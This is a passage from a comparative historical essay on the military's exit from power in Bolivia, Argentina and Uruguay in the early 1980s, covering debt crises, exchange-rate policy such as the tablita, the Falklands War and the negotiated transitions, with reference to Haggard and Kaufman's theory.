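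The timetable did not last. The CEPB had already called for a faster exit, and the Church and the national union confederation, the COB, joined it in seeking a way to get the military out. The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories of protest, reports that students blocked the streets of La Paz in early September and tens of thousands of people joined a hunger march. On 17 September the COB brought some 100,000 people into the capital and began a general strike. The military agreed that day to recall the Congress elected in 1980 and accept its choice of president. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bolivian military rulers to bring back democracy* (1982) reported that the unions then called off the strike after one day. Siles Zuazo took office on 10 October.

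The officers had lost control of the timetable and had to accept Siles Zuazo, whom they had kept out of office two years earlier. They left on weak terms, as Haggard and Kaufman would expect. However, recalling the old Congress instead of holding a new election left Siles Zuazo with only 36 percent of the seats. The conservative parties that controlled the rest had their own reasons to prefer this arrangement, and it may have reassured the officers too.

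### Did the economy drive the soldiers out?

Cocaine is an obvious alternative explanation. Dunkerley cites estimates that production was worth $2 billion in 1981, more than twice the value of the country's legal exports in 1982. The trade helped the government survive the near-bankruptcy of the state, and officers in La Paz abandoned a coup in June 1981 in return for large payments. But it also weakened the regime by giving officers a reason to fight over postings, since a commander in the right district could grow rich. Santa Cruz had eleven garrison commanders in 15 months. Most of the money went to traffickers and officers, so it did not solve the treasury's problem.

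Diplomatic isolation is hard to separate from the economy, because much of its effect came through loans Bolivia could not get. The isolation was also easing before military rule ended. The United States was ready to restore relations when Torrelio took over, a full year before the military gave up power, although it continued to press for an elected government.

Repression had also eased. It had hurt the regime most in January 1981, when paramilitaries killed eight leaders of a left-wing party, one of them the son of a general. The killings turned much of the middle class against the government and convinced many officers that Arce was out of control. They help explain why he fell a month later and why so few civilians defended the military in 1982, but not why the military left power when it did.

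Divisions in the army were the most direct cause of García Meza's fall, and they predated the slump. Officers trained after the 1952 revolution resented the seniors who held the best posts, and this quarrel had contributed to the coup of November 1978. In 1981 the rebels complained about cocaine, purges and an illegal gem-mining contract that implicated all three members of the junta. An emergency economic plan was only one of their demands. Haggard and Kaufman's claim that crisis divides officers is therefore only partly right here. Their claim that divided militaries manage crises badly fits Bolivia better, since García Meza was too weak to devalue and no faction could commit the others to a program. However, Guevara's civilian government had also been unable to act, so military rule was not the only obstacle.

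The best evidence for an economic cause comes from the last year of military rule. Under Torrelio, conflict among the officers declined, repression eased and relations with Washington improved, yet the military could not stay in power. Wages were falling faster, unions had recovered their strength and business leaders wanted the soldiers gone. This was partly a delayed effect of 1981, when, in Dunkerley's words, the military had "all but destroyed itself", and many officers were ready to leave to protect the institution. But if the government had been able to pay its employees and obtain foreign loans, Torrelio might well have kept to his slow timetable for leaving power, or abandoned it.

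The miners' strikes came before the promise of elections and probably helped bring it about. The marches of September 1982 brought the handover forward by about ten months, after the commanders had already decided to give up power.

### The hyperinflation came later

Hyperinflation played no part in the military's exit. Morales dates its start to April 1984, 18 months after Siles Zuazo took office, and its end to August or September 1985. Prices rose more than 650-fold in that time, and in the worst month they nearly tripled. His figures show how inflation got out of control:

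| | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inflation, percent | 124 | 276 | 1,281 | 11,750 |
| Public-sector deficit, percent of GDP | 14.2 | 17.0 | 21.2 | 8.1 |
| Real wages, 1980 = 100 | 67 | 63 | 61 | 59 |

The military left a large deficit and no obvious way to finance it. After foreign credit dried up in 1981, the central bank began creating money to cover the gap. Morales estimates that this could sustainably raise at most 10 to 12 percent of GDP a year, with inflation at around 300 percent. Printing money faster would soon raise less revenue, as people stopped holding pesos. The deficit was already above this limit in 1982, when the military governed for nine months of the year. Even a capable successor government would have had high inflation unless it cut the deficit quickly or found new lenders.

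Siles Zuazo's government did neither, and some of its decisions made matters worse. It kept paying foreign banks until 1984, even though debt payments exceeded new loans. Kehoe and colleagues put debt service at 63 percent of export earnings that year. The government also kept the official price of the dollar far below the market price to protect urban workers from more expensive imports. State mining and oil companies had to sell their dollars at the official price, which deprived the public sector of revenue. As inflation accelerated, taxes also lost value between the due date and payment.

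Soon after taking office, the government converted dollar deposits and debts into pesos. It had some reason to, since the military governments had already spent much of the dollar reserves that commercial banks kept at the central bank. But savers lost heavily and took their money elsewhere, and bank deposits fell from 14.8 percent of GDP in 1982 to 4.0 percent in 1985. Morales thinks the conversion damaged confidence but doubts it caused the hyperinflation.

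Wages were the hardest political problem. Workers had lost a third of their real pay in two years, and their unions had helped bring Siles Zuazo to power. In November 1983 he devalued the peso and announced an austerity program. After union members went on hunger strike, he offered to raise the minimum wage by 57 percent and freeze the price of basic goods for four months, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bolivian crisis defused*. Concessions like these undid much of what the devaluation was meant to achieve. His government attempted six stabilization programs in all, and Congress, the unions and business groups each resisted parts of them.

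The military was mostly responsible for the debt, the lack of credit and the initial high inflation. The hyperinflation that followed was less inevitable. Víctor Paz Estenssoro, who succeeded Siles Zuazo in August 1985, inherited even worse finances, but he freed prices and the exchange rate and sharply cut the deficit. Inflation fell to 14.6 percent in 1987. The public was more willing to accept austerity in 1985 than in 1982, and Paz Estenssoro was more willing to use force than Siles Zuazo had been. When unions struck against the program for 16 days, his government declared a state of siege and arrested their leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bolivia Orders State of Siege as Strike Talks Fail*.

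## Argentina, 1976–1983

Argentina's military government lost control of the economy in early 1981 and lost a war with Britain in June 1982. The two failures came so close together that it is hard to tell which ended military rule. The economic failure began with a reform that made many Argentines better off for two years.

### Easy credit and guaranteed deposits

General Jorge Videla became president after the coup of March 1976. He appointed José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz, a steel executive from a ranching family, as economy minister. Argentina was then close to default. *The Return of International Finance and the Martínez de Hoz Plan* (García Heras, 2018) reports that the country's foreign debt was not large, but much of it fell due soon and the central bank had almost no reserves. Martínez de Hoz raised $300 million in emergency loans from American and European banks, negotiated a six-month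 delay with other creditors and restored relations with the IMF and the World Bank.

Economy minister José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz wanted to replace state direction of the economy with free markets, but the ruling officers restricted what he could do. They wanted more money for the armed forces, and they wanted to avoid unemployment and a steep fall in wages while fighting the guerrillas. *Argentina's Economic Reforms of the 1990s in Contemporary and Historical Perspective*, by Cavallo and Cavallo Runde, puts government spending at 31 percent of GDP in 1978, slightly more than in the year before the coup.

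Martínez de Hoz moved much faster with the banks. From June 1977 they could set their own interest rates, but the state guaranteed their deposits in full. A badly run bank could therefore attract savers by offering higher interest rates than its competitors, and savers had no reason to ask whether it was sound, because the central bank would repay them if its loans went bad. Powell, in *Discussion of the History of Argentina 2*, considers this reform, combined with weak supervision, a key cause of the later crisis.

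The government also began to finance its deficit by borrowing instead of printing money. This pushed up interest rates at home, so firms borrowed abroad. The central bank bought the dollars they brought in and paid for them with new pesos, so the money supply kept growing. Inflation was 176 percent in both 1977 and 1978.

### How the tablita worked

In December 1978 Martínez de Hoz tried to bring inflation down by publishing a schedule of small future devaluations, known as the *tablita*, or little table. The price of the dollar would rise by a little over 5 percent in January 1979 and by slightly less each month after that. Uruguay used the same method.

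In theory, foreign competition would hold down Argentine prices. If imported shoes cost $10, an Argentine shoemaker cannot charge much more than that in pesos. When the dollar rises by 4 percent a month, he cannot raise his prices much faster than that for long. Firms would also expect lower inflation because of the schedule and plan smaller price increases.

Competition from imports did little to hold down the prices of rents, haircuts and restaurant meals, which nobody can import, and the government was slow to remove the barriers that protected many Argentine manufacturers. Prices therefore continued to rise faster than the peso price of the dollar.

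Suppose a dollar costs 1,000 pesos, and a pair of Argentine shoes and an imported pair each cost $10, or 10,000 pesos. Over the next year Argentine prices double, but the dollar rises by only 50 percent, to 1,500 pesos. The Argentine pair now costs 20,000 pesos, or $13.33, while the imported pair still costs $10, or 15,000 pesos. The peso has become overvalued by a third, and the Argentine shoemaker loses customers at home and abroad even though he is as efficient as before.

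The same gap rewards anyone who borrows in dollars. Suppose an investor borrows $1,000 at 12 percent, changes it into 1 million pesos and lends the pesos for a year at 90 percent. At the end of the year he has 1.9 million pesos. He owes $1,120, which at 1,500 pesos to the dollar costs him 1.68 million. He keeps 220,000 pesos, or about $147, without having put in any money of his own. The trade pays whenever:

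*1 + peso interest rate > (1 + dollar interest rate) × (1 + rise in the price of the dollar)*

Here, 1.90 is greater than 1.12 × 1.50, or 1.68. But the profit disappears if the dollar ends the year above 1,696 pesos, only 13 percent more than the scheduled rate. If it reaches 2,000, the investor loses 340,000 pesos. Everyone who has made this trade therefore has good reason to watch for signs of a devaluation and to convert their pesos back to dollars before the others do.

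Dornbusch and de Pablo (1990), in *From Martinez de Hoz to Alfonsin*, calculate that in December 1979 an investor could earn more than 50 percent a year by borrowing in New York and lending in Buenos Aires. Gross external debt rose from $12.5 billion to $19 billion in 1979 alone. Much of the new money went into the central bank's reserves, and their growth made the government's schedule of preannounced devaluations look safe.

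### Sweet money

In 1979 the dollar rose by 65 percent against the peso, and Argentine consumer prices rose by 160 percent. In 1980 the figures were 38 and 101 percent. Over the two years, Argentine prices measured in dollars rose to 2.3 times their earlier level, while prices in the United States rose by about a quarter. Dornbusch and de Pablo use wholesale prices, which include fewer services, and find a smaller overvaluation, though still more than 50 percent.

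Dornbusch (1984) notes in *Argentina Since Martinez de Hoz* that services in Buenos Aires in 1980 cost several times what they did in New York, and that Argentine incomes bought extraordinary amounts of foreign goods. Real wages rose by more than a quarter between 1978 and 1980. Families took holidays abroad and came home with televisions, and people called the period *plata dulce*, or sweet money. But exporters and manufacturers who competed with imports were already in trouble.

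The tablita would have left the peso overvalued even if inflation had fallen as planned. Suppose inflation falls from 8 percent a month to 7, 6, 5 and then 4, while the dollar rises by 4 percent a month throughout. By the time inflation reaches 4 percent, Argentine goods have become about 10 percent more expensive in dollars. Inflation must then stay below 4 percent until they are competitive again, which will probably take a recession. Dornbusch and de Pablo point out that the currency is therefore badly overvalued just when the government seems to have defeated inflation. Savers who doubt that the government will tolerate the recession will sell their pesos first.

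Economists disagree about how far the budget was to blame. Buera and Nicolini's *The Monetary and Fiscal History of Argentina, 1960-2017* (2019) traces the country's repeated crises to its failure to control fiscal deficits. Powell largely sympathizes but thinks this explanation leaves out too much, including the banks. In Cavallo and Cavallo Runde's figures, the deficit was 8 percent of GDP in 1977, 9 percent in 1980 and 17 percent in 1981, so most of the increase came after the tablita had collapsed. Dornbusch, however, finds a large fiscal expansion in 1980. The deficit probably made the tablita harder to maintain, but the overvalued peso and the fragile banks better explain why the run began when it did.

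### The run on the peso

The first major bank failed in March 1980, and three more soon followed. The authorities eventually liquidated 71 banks. The state had guaranteed the deposits, so it bore the cost. Savers moved into dollars, and the central bank, which was still selling them at the scheduled price, lost nearly $3 billion of reserves in 1980.

In October 1980 the junta announced that General Roberto Viola would succeed Videla the following March. Viola would not promise to keep the tablita, the schedule of preannounced devaluations, so savers expected a larger devaluation. The central bank lost another $3 billion in reserves in the first three months of 1981. In February Martínez de Hoz devalued the peso by 10 percent beyond the schedule, and he left office in March.

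Haggard and Kaufman would expect a run like this when rulers cannot commit their successors to a policy. But the central bank had been losing reserves for months before the junta chose Viola, so the succession made an existing run worse. Dornbusch thinks Martínez de Hoz had a stronger political mandate than any of the ministers who followed him. That security let him keep the tablita long after exporters and manufacturers had begun to suffer. Dornbusch and de Pablo conclude that his program "reveals an arrogance of power of which only totalitarian regimes are capable".

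Most of the borrowed money left the country. Dornbusch and de Pablo estimate that Argentina's external debt grew by $26.8 billion between 1978 and 1982, while Argentines' private assets abroad grew by $23.4 billion. The central bank had in effect borrowed dollars and sold them cheaply to anyone who wanted to move savings overseas. *External Debt, Budget Deficits and Disequilibrium Exchange Rates* (Dornbusch 1984) reports that Chileans responded to their own overvalued currency mainly by importing consumer goods. Because Argentines held so much abroad, the country as a whole was less insolvent than its government, but the government could not use those private assets to pay its creditors.

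### How private debts became public

Viola's economy minister, Lorenzo Sigaut, devalued repeatedly. By June 1981 the dollar cost 118 percent more than it had in December. If a firm had borrowed $1 million when the dollar was worth 2,000 pesos, its debt had grown from 2 billion pesos to 4.36 billion. Firms that had borrowed in pesos were hardly safer, because banks had to offer very high interest to keep savers from buying dollars. A peso debt that a firm kept renewing grew by 60 percent in real terms between late 1979 and mid-1981, faster than almost any investment could earn.

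Sigaut feared that firms with foreign loans would all rush to buy dollars to repay them, so he offered to guarantee the future price of the dollar to firms that renewed their loans. For example, if the central bank promised dollars at 10,000 pesos and the market price was 40,000 when the loan fell due, it would lose 30,000 pesos on each dollar. The central bank printed money to cover such losses, which added to inflation.

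In July 1982, after the war, a new economic team also reduced the real value of the debts that firms owed in pesos. Domingo Cavallo, the president of the central bank, capped interest on most of these debts at about 6 percent a month, while prices were rising by about 10 percent a month and, at first, much faster. Even at 10 percent monthly inflation, a debt would lose over a third of its real value in a year. The policy saved many firms from bankruptcy at the expense of people with bank deposits.

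Sources still disagree about who turned the private foreign debts into public ones. Cavallo and Cavallo Runde say that Cavallo tied the guaranteed dollar price to inflation, and that his successor, Julio González del Solar, gave in to large firms by tying it to the much lower controlled interest rate and then nationalized the debts. Cavallo is defending his own record. Canal Abierto's *La deuda es nuestra las vaquitas son ajenas* (2019) claims that Cavallo nationalized $17 billion of private debt. That figure looks too high. The total external debt was $35.7 billion at the end of 1981, and the public part was about $20 billion according to Infobae (2022), so private debtors owed less than $16 billion. Both versions leave out Sigaut, who had introduced the guarantees a year before Cavallo took office.

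The rise in the state's share of the external debt, from 52 percent at the end of 1980 to 71.8 percent at the end of 1983, is less doubtful. Based on the totals below, the private sector owed about $13 billion at both dates, so the state accounted for the entire increase in the debt.

| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output, percent | −2.8 | 6.7 | 0.9 | −6.3 | −4.8 | 1.7 |
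| Inflation, percent | 174 | 159 | 101 | 104 | 165 | 334 |
| Real wages, 1980–82 average = 100 | 87 | 98 | 111 | 101 | 83 | 111 |
| External debt, $ billion | 12.5 | 19.0 | 27.2 | 35.7 | 43.6 | 44.8 |

The debt figures come from Dornbusch and de Pablo, and the others from Dornbusch, whose data for 1983 were preliminary. Output fell by about 11 percent over 1981 and 1982 together. The Falklands War caused part of the fall in 1982, but the recession was already severe when the war began.

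### From Viola to Galtieri

Viola began cautious talks with civilian politicians. In July 1981 five parties, including the Peronists and their main rivals, the Radicals, formed an alliance called the Multipartidaria to press for a return to elections. Industrialists and farmers, many of whom had welcomed the coup, complained openly about interest rates and the exchange rate.

The junta removed Viola in December, officially because of heart trouble. Dornbusch attributes his fall to his failure to control inflation and stop the loss of dollars. Hardline officers also disliked his talks with the political parties. The dispute over how much to concede to civilians began before the recession, but the economic crisis strengthened his opponents' case.

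However, the officers kept power and replaced Viola with General Leopoldo Galtieri, the army commander, who was less willing to negotiate and set no date for an election. His economy minister, Roberto Alemann, froze public-sector wages and promised to sell state companies. Alemann had strong political support, according to Dornbusch, and many business leaders approved of his plans. Their complaints about Viola had been largely about economic policy. They were not yet demanding that the army leave power, and Haggard and Kaufman's explanation depends on such a demand.

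The unions were more hostile. On 30 March 1982 a union confederation led by Saúl Ubaldini called a march on the Plaza de Mayo, the square in front of the presidential palace, under the slogan "peace, bread and work". The police broke it up and arrested more than a thousand people. It was one of the largest protests since the coup, and the military had not yet committed to giving up power. Three days later, Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, which Britain governed and Argentina claimed as the Malvinas, and cheering crowds filled the same square.

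### Was the invasion a diversion?

Historians David Rock and Suzanne Avellano wrote in 1986 that the regime had occupied the Falkland (Malvinas) Islands in a last attempt to consolidate its failing authority as the economic crisis deepened. Mira quotes them in *The Falklands–Malvinas War and transitions to democracy in Latin America* before questioning other parts of the usual account.

The fleet sailed on 28 March, two days before the march, so the march cannot have caused the landing. Admiral Jorge Anaya, the navy commander, had long wanted to take the islands, and his staff began to plan an invasion in December 1981, around the time Galtieri became president. The junta approved the planning in January and expected to act later in the year if talks with Britain failed.

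The junta brought forward the date of the Falklands invasion because of a dispute on South Georgia, another British-held island. On 19 March Argentine scrap-metal workers landed there without permission and raised their flag, and Britain sent a ship with marines to remove them. The junta feared that British reinforcements would soon make an invasion of the Falklands impossible, so it decided on 26 March to go ahead. The commanders knew that the unions were planning a march, but the risk of losing the chance to invade explains the timing better.

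The same government had nearly gone to war with Chile in December 1978 over three islands in the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of the continent. Argentina was in recession that year too, but its reserves were growing and foreign banks were eager to lend. The officers were therefore willing to consider fighting a neighbor over territory even without a debt crisis.

This evidence is stronger against the idea that the invasion was a sudden diversion than against a political motive in general. Output had already fallen by 6 percent in 1981 when planning began. Galtieri had just replaced an unpopular president and had reason to want a national triumph, especially as he did not expect Britain to fight for the islands. He and Anaya could have wanted the islands for their own sake and also hoped that taking them would make the regime popular. The recession probably strengthened the second motive,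 but the planning records cannot show how much that motive mattered.

### War against the country's creditors

The junta gave little thought to the economic consequences of the invasion. From 26 March, Alemann was in Cartagena, Colombia, trying to persuade bankers to refinance Argentina's debt. According to Infobae, he wanted $3.5 billion in long-term loans and the renewal of another $7.2 billion. He got a verbal commitment and flew back, unaware of the planned invasion. A colleague met him at the airport on 1 April with a rumor about the islands, but he did not believe it and went home to sleep. In the early hours of 2 April, he was summoned to an emergency cabinet meeting.

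The finance ministry moved most of the country's official reserves out of London before Britain froze Argentine assets. But Lloyds, a British bank, was Argentina's largest individual creditor, and British banks had joined many of the international loans. Argentina would not pay British banks while the two countries were at war, and the loan agreements made it hard to pay the other banks in a syndicate without paying the British ones. Alemann suspended repayments of principal and later offered the non-British banks their interest through an account in Switzerland. He also restricted purchases of foreign currency, because Argentines had withdrawn 4 percent of all bank deposits in the first week of April.

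Argentina was probably close to default before the war. Infobae reports that Alemann's advisers thought the country had enough money for only one or two more months of debt payments, and that the war let the government conceal this. *A Looming Foreign Debt Crisis, Aborted International Confidence Efforts* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Contemporary History* on 1981–82, also dates the debt crisis to before the war and argues that the war interrupted the effort to regain lenders' confidence. When Argentina surrendered on 14 June, two months before Mexico's announcement, it was about $2 billion behind on its payments.

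The war therefore made a bad financial position worse and left Alemann no chance to improve it. It also makes the causes of the regime's fall harder to separate, because economic trouble may have encouraged the invasion, which then cut the government off from the loans it needed to deal with that trouble.

### Defeat or economic failure?

The timing strongly suggests that defeat in the Falklands War was the immediate cause of the military's exit. Galtieri fell within days of the surrender. The navy and air force withdrew from the junta, and the army alone chose General Reynaldo Bignone as president. When he took office on 1 July, he promised to hold elections. The military had made no such promise during the previous two years of economic crisis. It had replaced one president with another and looked for a new economic policy, and it stopped trying to stay in power only after the defeat.

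Mira objects that defeat did not bring down the regime by itself. The British did not occupy any of the mainland, the army kept control of the country, and more than 16 months passed between the surrender and the election. The officers tried to prolong this period to protect themselves from prosecution. In his view, they could not stay longer because they could not manage the economy. Defeat instead discredited them so badly that the parties refused to negotiate a joint agreement on the transition, of the kind civilians negotiated elsewhere in the region.

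Mira is right that the army did not simply collapse. But the long delay before it left power is weak evidence for an economic cause, because Bignone had promised elections at the start of that delay. The dispute during those months was mainly about when the military would leave and on what terms. Economic failure in that period could have hastened the handover, but it could not have caused a decision that had already been made.

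The state of the economy in 1983 also fits Mira's argument poorly. Output grew a little, and real wages recovered from their mid-1982 low. Dornbusch credits the last military governments' ministers with trying to keep conditions tolerable for the transition, even if that meant more inflation. Workers in Buenos Aires were better paid when the military handed over power than when it invaded the Falklands. But annual inflation was above 300 percent, and the government had again fallen behind on its foreign debts.

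The economy still mattered in two ways. First, by the time of the invasion, few groups outside the armed forces had much reason to defend the regime. A popular government might have survived defeat, or at least replaced its leaders and carried on. Second, after the surrender, the officers had no prosperity to offer in place of victory and no foreign lender that would finance a recovery. Economic failure made it hard for the regime to survive the defeat, but there is little sign that the economy was about to end military rule in March 1982, before the invasion.

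### The officers' failed amnesty

The officers' most urgent concern was avoiding punishment for torturing and killing thousands of people. In September 1983 Bignone's government passed a law granting them amnesty. The amnesty would last only if the next government respected it, and most people expected the Peronists to win the election. Their candidate, Ítalo Luder, was willing to let the amnesty stand. Raúl Alfonsín, the Radical candidate, promised to overturn it and accused Peronist union leaders of making a secret deal with the military. He offered no proof at the time, though Mira says witnesses have since confirmed that there was one.

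On 30 October Alfonsín won with about 52 percent of the vote to Luder's 40. He took office on 10 December, and Congress annulled the amnesty before the end of the month. In 1985 a civilian court sentenced Videla to life in prison and Viola to 17 years. In 1986 and 1987 Congress passed two laws that stopped most of the other trials, and Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, pardoned the junta leaders in 1990.

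The military left power on very weak terms, as Haggard and Kaufman would predict, though its defeat could explain this just as well as the economy. The terms also depended on the election result, since the same defeated and bankrupt military might have kept its amnesty if Luder had won.

### Without the war

The evidence from the first three months of 1982 is mixed. Manufacturing output rose by 4 percent from the previous quarter, and inflation did not accelerate sharply when Alemann abolished Sigaut's separate exchange rates. But Alemann restrained inflation partly by barely devaluing the peso in January and not devaluing it at all in February, the method that had failed under Martínez de Hoz. He also needed more than $10 billion in new and renewed loans that year. Even if the banks had kept their verbal promise in April, they would hardly have lent freely after Mexico stopped paying in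 August. Argentina would probably have defaulted by the end of 1982 even without the Falklands War.

It is less certain that the regime would have fallen. The officers had responded to one economic failure by replacing Viola and could have replaced Galtieri too. They also had much more to fear from the courts than earlier juntas, so they had a reason to stay in power. But Rock and Avellano noted that 1983 was Argentina's fourth return to civilian government in 25 years, and that such changes had usually followed a balance-of-payments crisis. The parties had already organized, the unions were protesting in the streets again, and the three services had little confidence in one another.

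Without the war, the military would most plausibly have negotiated its way out of power in 1984 or 1985, though no document can confirm this. It would have bargained with the Multipartidaria as a whole and probably obtained an amnesty that the next government had agreed to in advance. On this view, the war brought the exit forward by a year or two and removed most of the officers' protection from prosecution. Even without the war, the debt crisis would have made it very difficult for them to govern for the rest of the decade.

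## Uruguay, 1980–1985

In November 1980 Uruguay's ruling officers held a referendum on a constitution that would have given the armed forces lasting power over elected governments. Voters rejected it, and the officers accepted the result. The economy grew by about 6 percent that year. The military's exit therefore began during a boom, two years before the crash, although Haggard and Kaufman class Uruguay as a crisis transition.

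### The plebiscite

Uruguay had been a democracy for most of the century. Two parties, the Colorados and the Blancos (officially the National Party), had dominated its politics since the 1800s. In June 1973 the elected president, Juan María Bordaberry, closed Congress with the army's backing. The army had just defeated the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla movement, and it then banned most of the left and suspended the two traditional parties.

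The 1980 draft constitution restored elections, parties and an independent judiciary, but, according to WashU Law's *Constitutional Failure, Democratic Success* (2025), a National Security Council run by the military could overrule them all. The left would stay illegal, and the Colorados and Blancos would have to agree on a single presidential candidate for the first five-year term. Some of the regime's civilian allies warned that voters might reject a plan the parties had not helped to write. A general replied that they were there to make a constitution, not to look for results (quoted in Rial, *Los partidos politicos uruguayos en el proceso de transicion hacia la democracia*, 1990).

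Official advertising equated a No vote with communism. Most of the capital's newspapers and television stations supported the draft constitution, and only one outlet, a new Colorado weekly, campaigned against it. Gonzalez reports in *Uruguay, 1980-1981* that 87 percent of registered voters took part and that 57 percent of the valid votes were against the draft. Most observers had expected the government to win, by fraud if necessary.

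The boom had not reached everyone, so the vote could still have been an economic protest. Sitios de Memoria's *Hace 30 años el pueblo impidió el fraude y dijo no* (2010), an article commemorating the vote, claims that real wages in 1980 were half their 1971 level. According to Gonzalez, even the officers were worried about wages by then.

His analysis of the results gives this idea little support. Across Uruguay's 19 departments, measures of urbanization, white-collar employment and industrial employment explained about 85 percent of the variation in the left's vote in 1971, but only 19 percent of the variation in the No vote of 1980. Opposition to the draft seems to have cut across class and party. But this test could detect only protest concentrated in particular places, so it would not show the effect of a nationwide fall in wages.

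### Why the officers accepted defeat

Fraud would have been difficult because, as Rial points out, the regime had left in place the electoral court and the safeguards that had protected the ballot since the early twentieth century. The officers could still have ignored the result, and Gonzalez gives several reasons why they did not.

Uruguay's officers may have shared the country's respect for elections and civilian government. In 1976 President Bordaberry wanted to abolish the parties permanently and give the armed forces a formal place at the head of the state. The officers removed him and announced that they did not want the historic responsibility for destroying the traditional parties. They kept civilians in the presidency until 1981.

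The generals also made the main decisions as a group and retired on schedule, and no commander stood above the rest as Pinochet did in Chile. Gonzalez thinks they disagreed about the country's political future. All the factions had agreed to let the voters decide, so none could easily reject the result.

Rial stresses the officers' self-interest. After the defeat, they could keep governing by force, with fewer allies every year, or protect the armed forces as an institution and negotiate a way out. Most preferred to negotiate. In 1981 the military adopted a new timetable, with party primaries in 1982, a general election in 1984 and a handover in March 1985. Gonzalez described the timetable in a paper he presented in March 1982, eight months before the currency collapsed, and the military kept to it.

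The military had not yet agreed to restore full democracy. Handelman, in *Politics and Plebiscites*, thought the 1980 plebiscite had put pressure on the regime but that major obstacles remained, including the military's "capacity for self-delusion" about its popularity. In September 1981 the generals made one of their own, Gregorio Álvarez, president. He had political ambitions, and many officers still hoped to get the parties to accept what voters had rejected.

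### The crash of 1982

Uruguay had adopted a tablita like Argentina's in 1978, and at first it worked well. Oddone and Marandino's *The History of Uruguay* reports that annual inflation fell from 83 percent in December 1979 to 11 percent in November 1982. The government had also cut its overall deficit to 1.1 percent of GDP by 1980, so its finances looked much healthier than Argentina's.

Much of the boom depended on Argentina. While the Argentine peso was overvalued, Argentines found Uruguay cheap, so they bought its goods, took holidays on its beaches and invested in apartments there. Then Argentina abandoned its own tablita. By June 1981 a $50 hotel room in Punta del Este, Uruguay's main resort, cost an Argentine family more than twice as many pesos as it had six months earlier. Uruguay was still following its tablita, so it could not devalue to win these customers back.

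Growth slowed in 1981, and in 1982 output fell by 9.4 percent. Tax revenue weakened, and the budget deficit rose by 2.1 percent of GDP between 1980 and 1981. Foreign lenders were becoming more cautious, so the central bank created credit to help cover the deficit while selling dollars to defend the exchange rate. Oddone and Marandino see this as a standard balance-of-payments crisis caused by a budget deficit. Their account fits the last year of the tablita well, but the deficit had been small until the slump, so it was partly a result of the trouble that began in Argentina.

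On 26 November 1982 the government gave up the tablita, and the price of the dollar rose by 149 percent. Private borrowers owed 53 percent of the country's foreign-currency debt at the end of 1981, a record for Uruguay. The devaluation made their debts two and a half times as large in pesos. Unemployment in Montevideo, the capital, rose from about 7 percent in 1981 to about 15 percent in 1983. Output kept falling in 1983 and, more slowly, in 1984, when it was at least 15 percent below its 1981 level.

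### What the crisis cost the state

When borrowers stopped repaying, the banks that had lent to them failed or nearly did. Savers assumed the state guaranteed their deposits, and in practice it did. The central bank bought bad loans from four failed banks and gave Citibank and Bank of America dollar bonds in exchange for theirs. It spent $1,141 million on bad loans and issued $755 million in debt to the two American banks. By 1984 these operations were adding 3.7 percent of GDP to the public deficit, almost half the total.

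Public debt rose from 20 percent of GDP in 1981 to 122 percent in 1985. Devaluation explains only part of this. Suppose the dollar doubled in real terms and output fell by 15 percent. With no new borrowing, the ratio would have become:

*20 × 2 ÷ 0.85 = 47*

Most of the other 75 points must have come from interest and from new debt, including the cost of the bank rescue. Some of the borrowing went to rebuild the central bank's reserves, which grew from 5.5 percent of GDP in 1982 to 12.3 percent in 1984, so the gross figure somewhat overstates the damage.

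Ordinary overspending was a smaller problem. In an earlier version (2017) of their study in *The Fiscal and Monetary History of Latin America*, Oddone and Marandino put the primary deficit at an average of 3.3 percent of GDP a year between 1974 and 1985. Foreign-currency public debt grew by 6.3 percent of GDP a year, almost twice the primary deficit.

Uruguay offers some support for Haggard and Kaufman's claim that divided militaries manage crises badly. Officers ran the state enterprises and treated them as power bases. Gonzalez cites the navy's plan for a fishing industry that would receive subsidies if it ran into trouble, even if this conflicted with general economic policy. At one point, the central bank and the main state bank followed contradictory policies. Yet the same officers had nearly balanced the budget by 1980, and their main mistake was keeping the tablita too long, a policy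 they agreed on.

### The primaries

Two days after the devaluation, Uruguayans voted in the party primaries. They could vote for any faction of a legal party, so the result also measured support for the regime. Wilson Ferreira Aldunate, the most popular Blanco, was in exile and wanted by the military for subversion. His allies took 81 percent of their party's vote. Among the Colorados, the faction that had supported the regime took only 31 percent.

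Rial saw no sign that the devaluation had affected the result of the primaries. Voters had only two days to feel its effects, but they had already lived through a year of recession. Judging by Rial's party figures, factions opposed to the military won about 69 percent of the votes, compared with the 57 percent who had voted No in the 1980 plebiscite. Rial gives 57 percent for the primaries and within a point of that for the plebiscite, which is hard to reconcile with his party figures. But voting was voluntary this time and turnout was only 60.5 percent, so the opposition's share of registered voters fell from about 49 to 42 percent. It is hard to tell from these results whether the recession had made the regime less popular, but they did show that its civilian allies could not win an election.

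### Business, unions and the street

By 1983 few organized groups were defending the government. Ranchers were its most outspoken critics among employers, according to Rial. They had reason to complain before the crash, because the overvalued peso reduced what they earned from exporting beef and wool. Manufacturers suffered badly from their debts, but they did not mobilize politically, Gillespie notes in *From Authoritarian Crises to Democratic Transitions*. Financial firms remained loyal to the government.

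Haggard and Kaufman expect business to turn against rulers in a crisis, but in Uruguay it mostly stopped supporting the military rather than actively opposing it. Rial thinks employers had little at stake in the transition because none of the main participants threatened private property. The crisis gave firms a reason to want different policies, and because the Colorados and Blancos were moderate, firms could safely accept the end of military rule.

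A 1981 law allowed workers to form associations again, but Rial points out that they were reluctant to join while firms were dismissing people. Union activists nevertheless held a large May Day rally in 1983 and formed a national coordinating body, the PIT. People in Montevideo began banging pots at night in protest. On 27 November 1983, several hundred thousand of the country's roughly three million people gathered in the capital to demand free elections. In January 1984 the PIT called a general strike, and the government banned it.

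Falling wages and unemployment must have brought many of these people out. But the revival was partly deliberate. The opposition parties coordinated the demonstrations with the unions and student groups. Rial argues that some officers tolerated the demonstrations because they wanted the left back in politics. In later work that Gillespie reviews, Gonzalez says the protests put useful pressure on the military because the opposition always kept them within limits.

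### From failed talks to the Naval Club

In mid-1983 a committee of generals met delegates from the Colorados, the Blancos and a small Catholic party, the Civic Union. The officers still wanted much of the 1980 draft constitution, including a lasting role in security policy. Because the talks were public, neither side could make concessions without its supporters noticing. In Rial's account the Blancos, who expected a hard line to win votes, walked out first, and the Colorados followed because they did not want to make a deal alone.

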